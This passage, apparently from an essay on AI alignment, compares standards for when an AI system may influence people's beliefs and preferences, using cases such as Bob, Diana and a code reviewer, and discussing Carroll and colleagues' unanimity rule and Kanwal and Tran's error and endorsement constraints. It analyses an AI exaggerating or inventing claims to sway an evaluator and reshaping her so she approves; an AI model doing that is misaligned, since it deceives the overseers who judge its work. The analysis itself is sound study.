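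Using Bob's initial standards protects him in this example. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, and would try to win him back if he changed his mind.

Another option is to judge persuasion by the standards Bob would have had at each point without the system. This is attractive because it lets him grow up and change his mind but gives the system no credit for converting him. The person he would have become is also an ordinary person, who doesn't need to know everything or remember a million lives.

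But it isn't obvious why the person Bob would have been without the system should have authority over him. Without it, he might have come under the influence of a human conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also point out that relying on this baseline means giving up on helping people improve their standards beyond what they would have managed alone.

A stricter version forbids the system from having any effect on how a person's cognitive state develops. That would rule out some influence most people would welcome. In one study listed by Bengio and colleagues, three rounds of conversation with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points among 2,190 people, and the effect was still there two months later. Under the stricter version, this counts as interference, just as spreading the theories would.

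The developer also has to choose the baseline carefully when the person is an evaluator. Without any AI system, the reviewer would have no patch to judge, so the developer has to imagine that the patch exists but that the system never explained it. Even then, the reviewer's unaided judgment may be a poor standard, because she might have misread the test results on her own.

### Choosing one standpoint or satisfying them all

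Most people would say that the original Bob's standards are the right ones, because conspiracy theories are false and the system led him into them. Carroll and colleagues show that this answer doesn't come from the structure of the model by describing a second case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and favours them, including at future times when she will be tired and won't want them.

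Many people who would side with the original Bob would also side with the energetic Diana, whose standards exist only because of the trainer's influence. A rule based only on the numbers would treat the two cases alike. To treat them differently, the developer must judge which standpoint is morally better or add facts that the numbers leave out, such as that the conspiracy theories are false.

The informed-evaluator test makes this choice by giving the informed self's standards priority over all others. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in the same category. They do not object to picking a standpoint that leads to good behaviour, but they think such a standpoint is hard to find in complex settings. They also doubt that anyone could get a person into an ideal state to ask her what she wants.

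Their own proposal requires agreement among standpoints, so it doesn't have to pick one. A system may influence a person only if, from every state she could reach, she would rate the system's overall behaviour at least as highly as its doing nothing. From the policies that pass this test, the developer then chooses one that no other policy beats from one standpoint without being worse from another.

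This protects Bob, because his original self would veto the conspiracy theories. But the tired Diana has a veto too, so her trainer can never nudge her. In both examples, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this may often be the case, and suggest that developers in that position should reconsider whether to build the system.

For evaluators, the requirement could rule out plain honesty. Suppose a reviewer might one day become so hostile to AI systems that she would rather make mistakes than accept their help. That possible self would veto a correct explanation of a test result, even if the reviewer never became that hostile. The earlier test gave the informed self too much authority over the actual one, and this requirement extends the problem by letting any possible self block any explanation.

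### Accuracy now and endorsement later

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the unanimity rule would probably often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems can't avoid changing what people want, so designers should set limits on how the systems do this. Their proposal keeps more of the informed-evaluator test than the others do, although they never mention a fully informed self.

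Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences. For each belief that affects what someone wants, they require that a system not be expected to increase its factual error:

E[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ)

Here *b*ₜ is the belief at one step, *b*ₜ₊₁ is the belief at the next, and E is the expected value. Like the informed-evaluator test, this test compares a person before and after the influence, but it measures her distance from what the evidence supports instead of using the judgment of an imaginary self. It also applies only to factual error, not to moral disagreement.

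The result depends on how the developer measures error, and Kanwal and Tran mention several options. One is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happens, counting a safe patch as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and heavily penalises misplaced near-certainty. For patches that the evidence says are 70% likely to be safe, a reviewer who starts at 40% would have these errors:

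| Her confidence | Average Brier score | Divergence from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, before any influence | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 70%, after an honest explanation | 0.21 | 0 |
| 99%, after an exaggerated one | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 10%, after an invented bug | 0.57 | 1.03 |

The honest explanation passes and the lie fails on both measures, the reverse of the informed-evaluator test's result. The exaggeration narrowly passes on the Brier score, because 99% is slightly closer to 70% than 40% is, but it clearly fails on the divergence. A developer who cares about overconfidence should choose the divergence, or require the system to do as well as an honest explanation would.

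Factual accuracy doesn't settle what people should want, so Kanwal and Tran add a constraint on endorsement. When the person looks back on the whole course of events at a set later time *T*, her dissatisfaction with it must be below some limit. This keeps the other main attraction of full-information accounts, that the standard is the person's own. The judge is now someone who will actually exist, so nobody has to ask whether a human mind could hold what she knows.

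But the system has also influenced her. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as using Bob's final opinion, because a system can satisfy it by changing her so that she never regrets the change. The constraint on factual error protects Bob as long as the conspiracy theories are false, but it doesn't protect Carlsmith's altruist, who is turned into a contented egoist by a novel that contains no falsehoods.

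For cases like hers, Kanwal and Tran also limit how far a system may move someone's preferences from what they would have been under a baseline. The baseline can be something other than life without the AI. For an educational system, it might be what a student would have come to want with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step, and require the total to stay within a budget.

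As they define it, a small lasting change can use up more of this budget than a large temporary one. If a reviewer's preferences move by one unit for 100 steps, the total is 100, but if they move by 50 units for one step and then return, the total is 50. The budget also doesn't distinguish good reasons for changing from bad ones. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that correcting students' mistaken beliefs changed what the students wanted from their education. A reviewer who learns that outages permanently destroy users' data may accept less risk from then on, and this sensible change would keep counting against the system that informed her.

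Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they haven't specified the budget, the baseline or how to measure dissatisfaction, and that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The choice of *T* is especially important for evaluators. If a patch works for four years and then deletes everyone's records, a reviewer who looks back after a month will endorse what the system told her. The developer would have to wait four years to hear her complain, and by then he would have trained several new systems on her approval.
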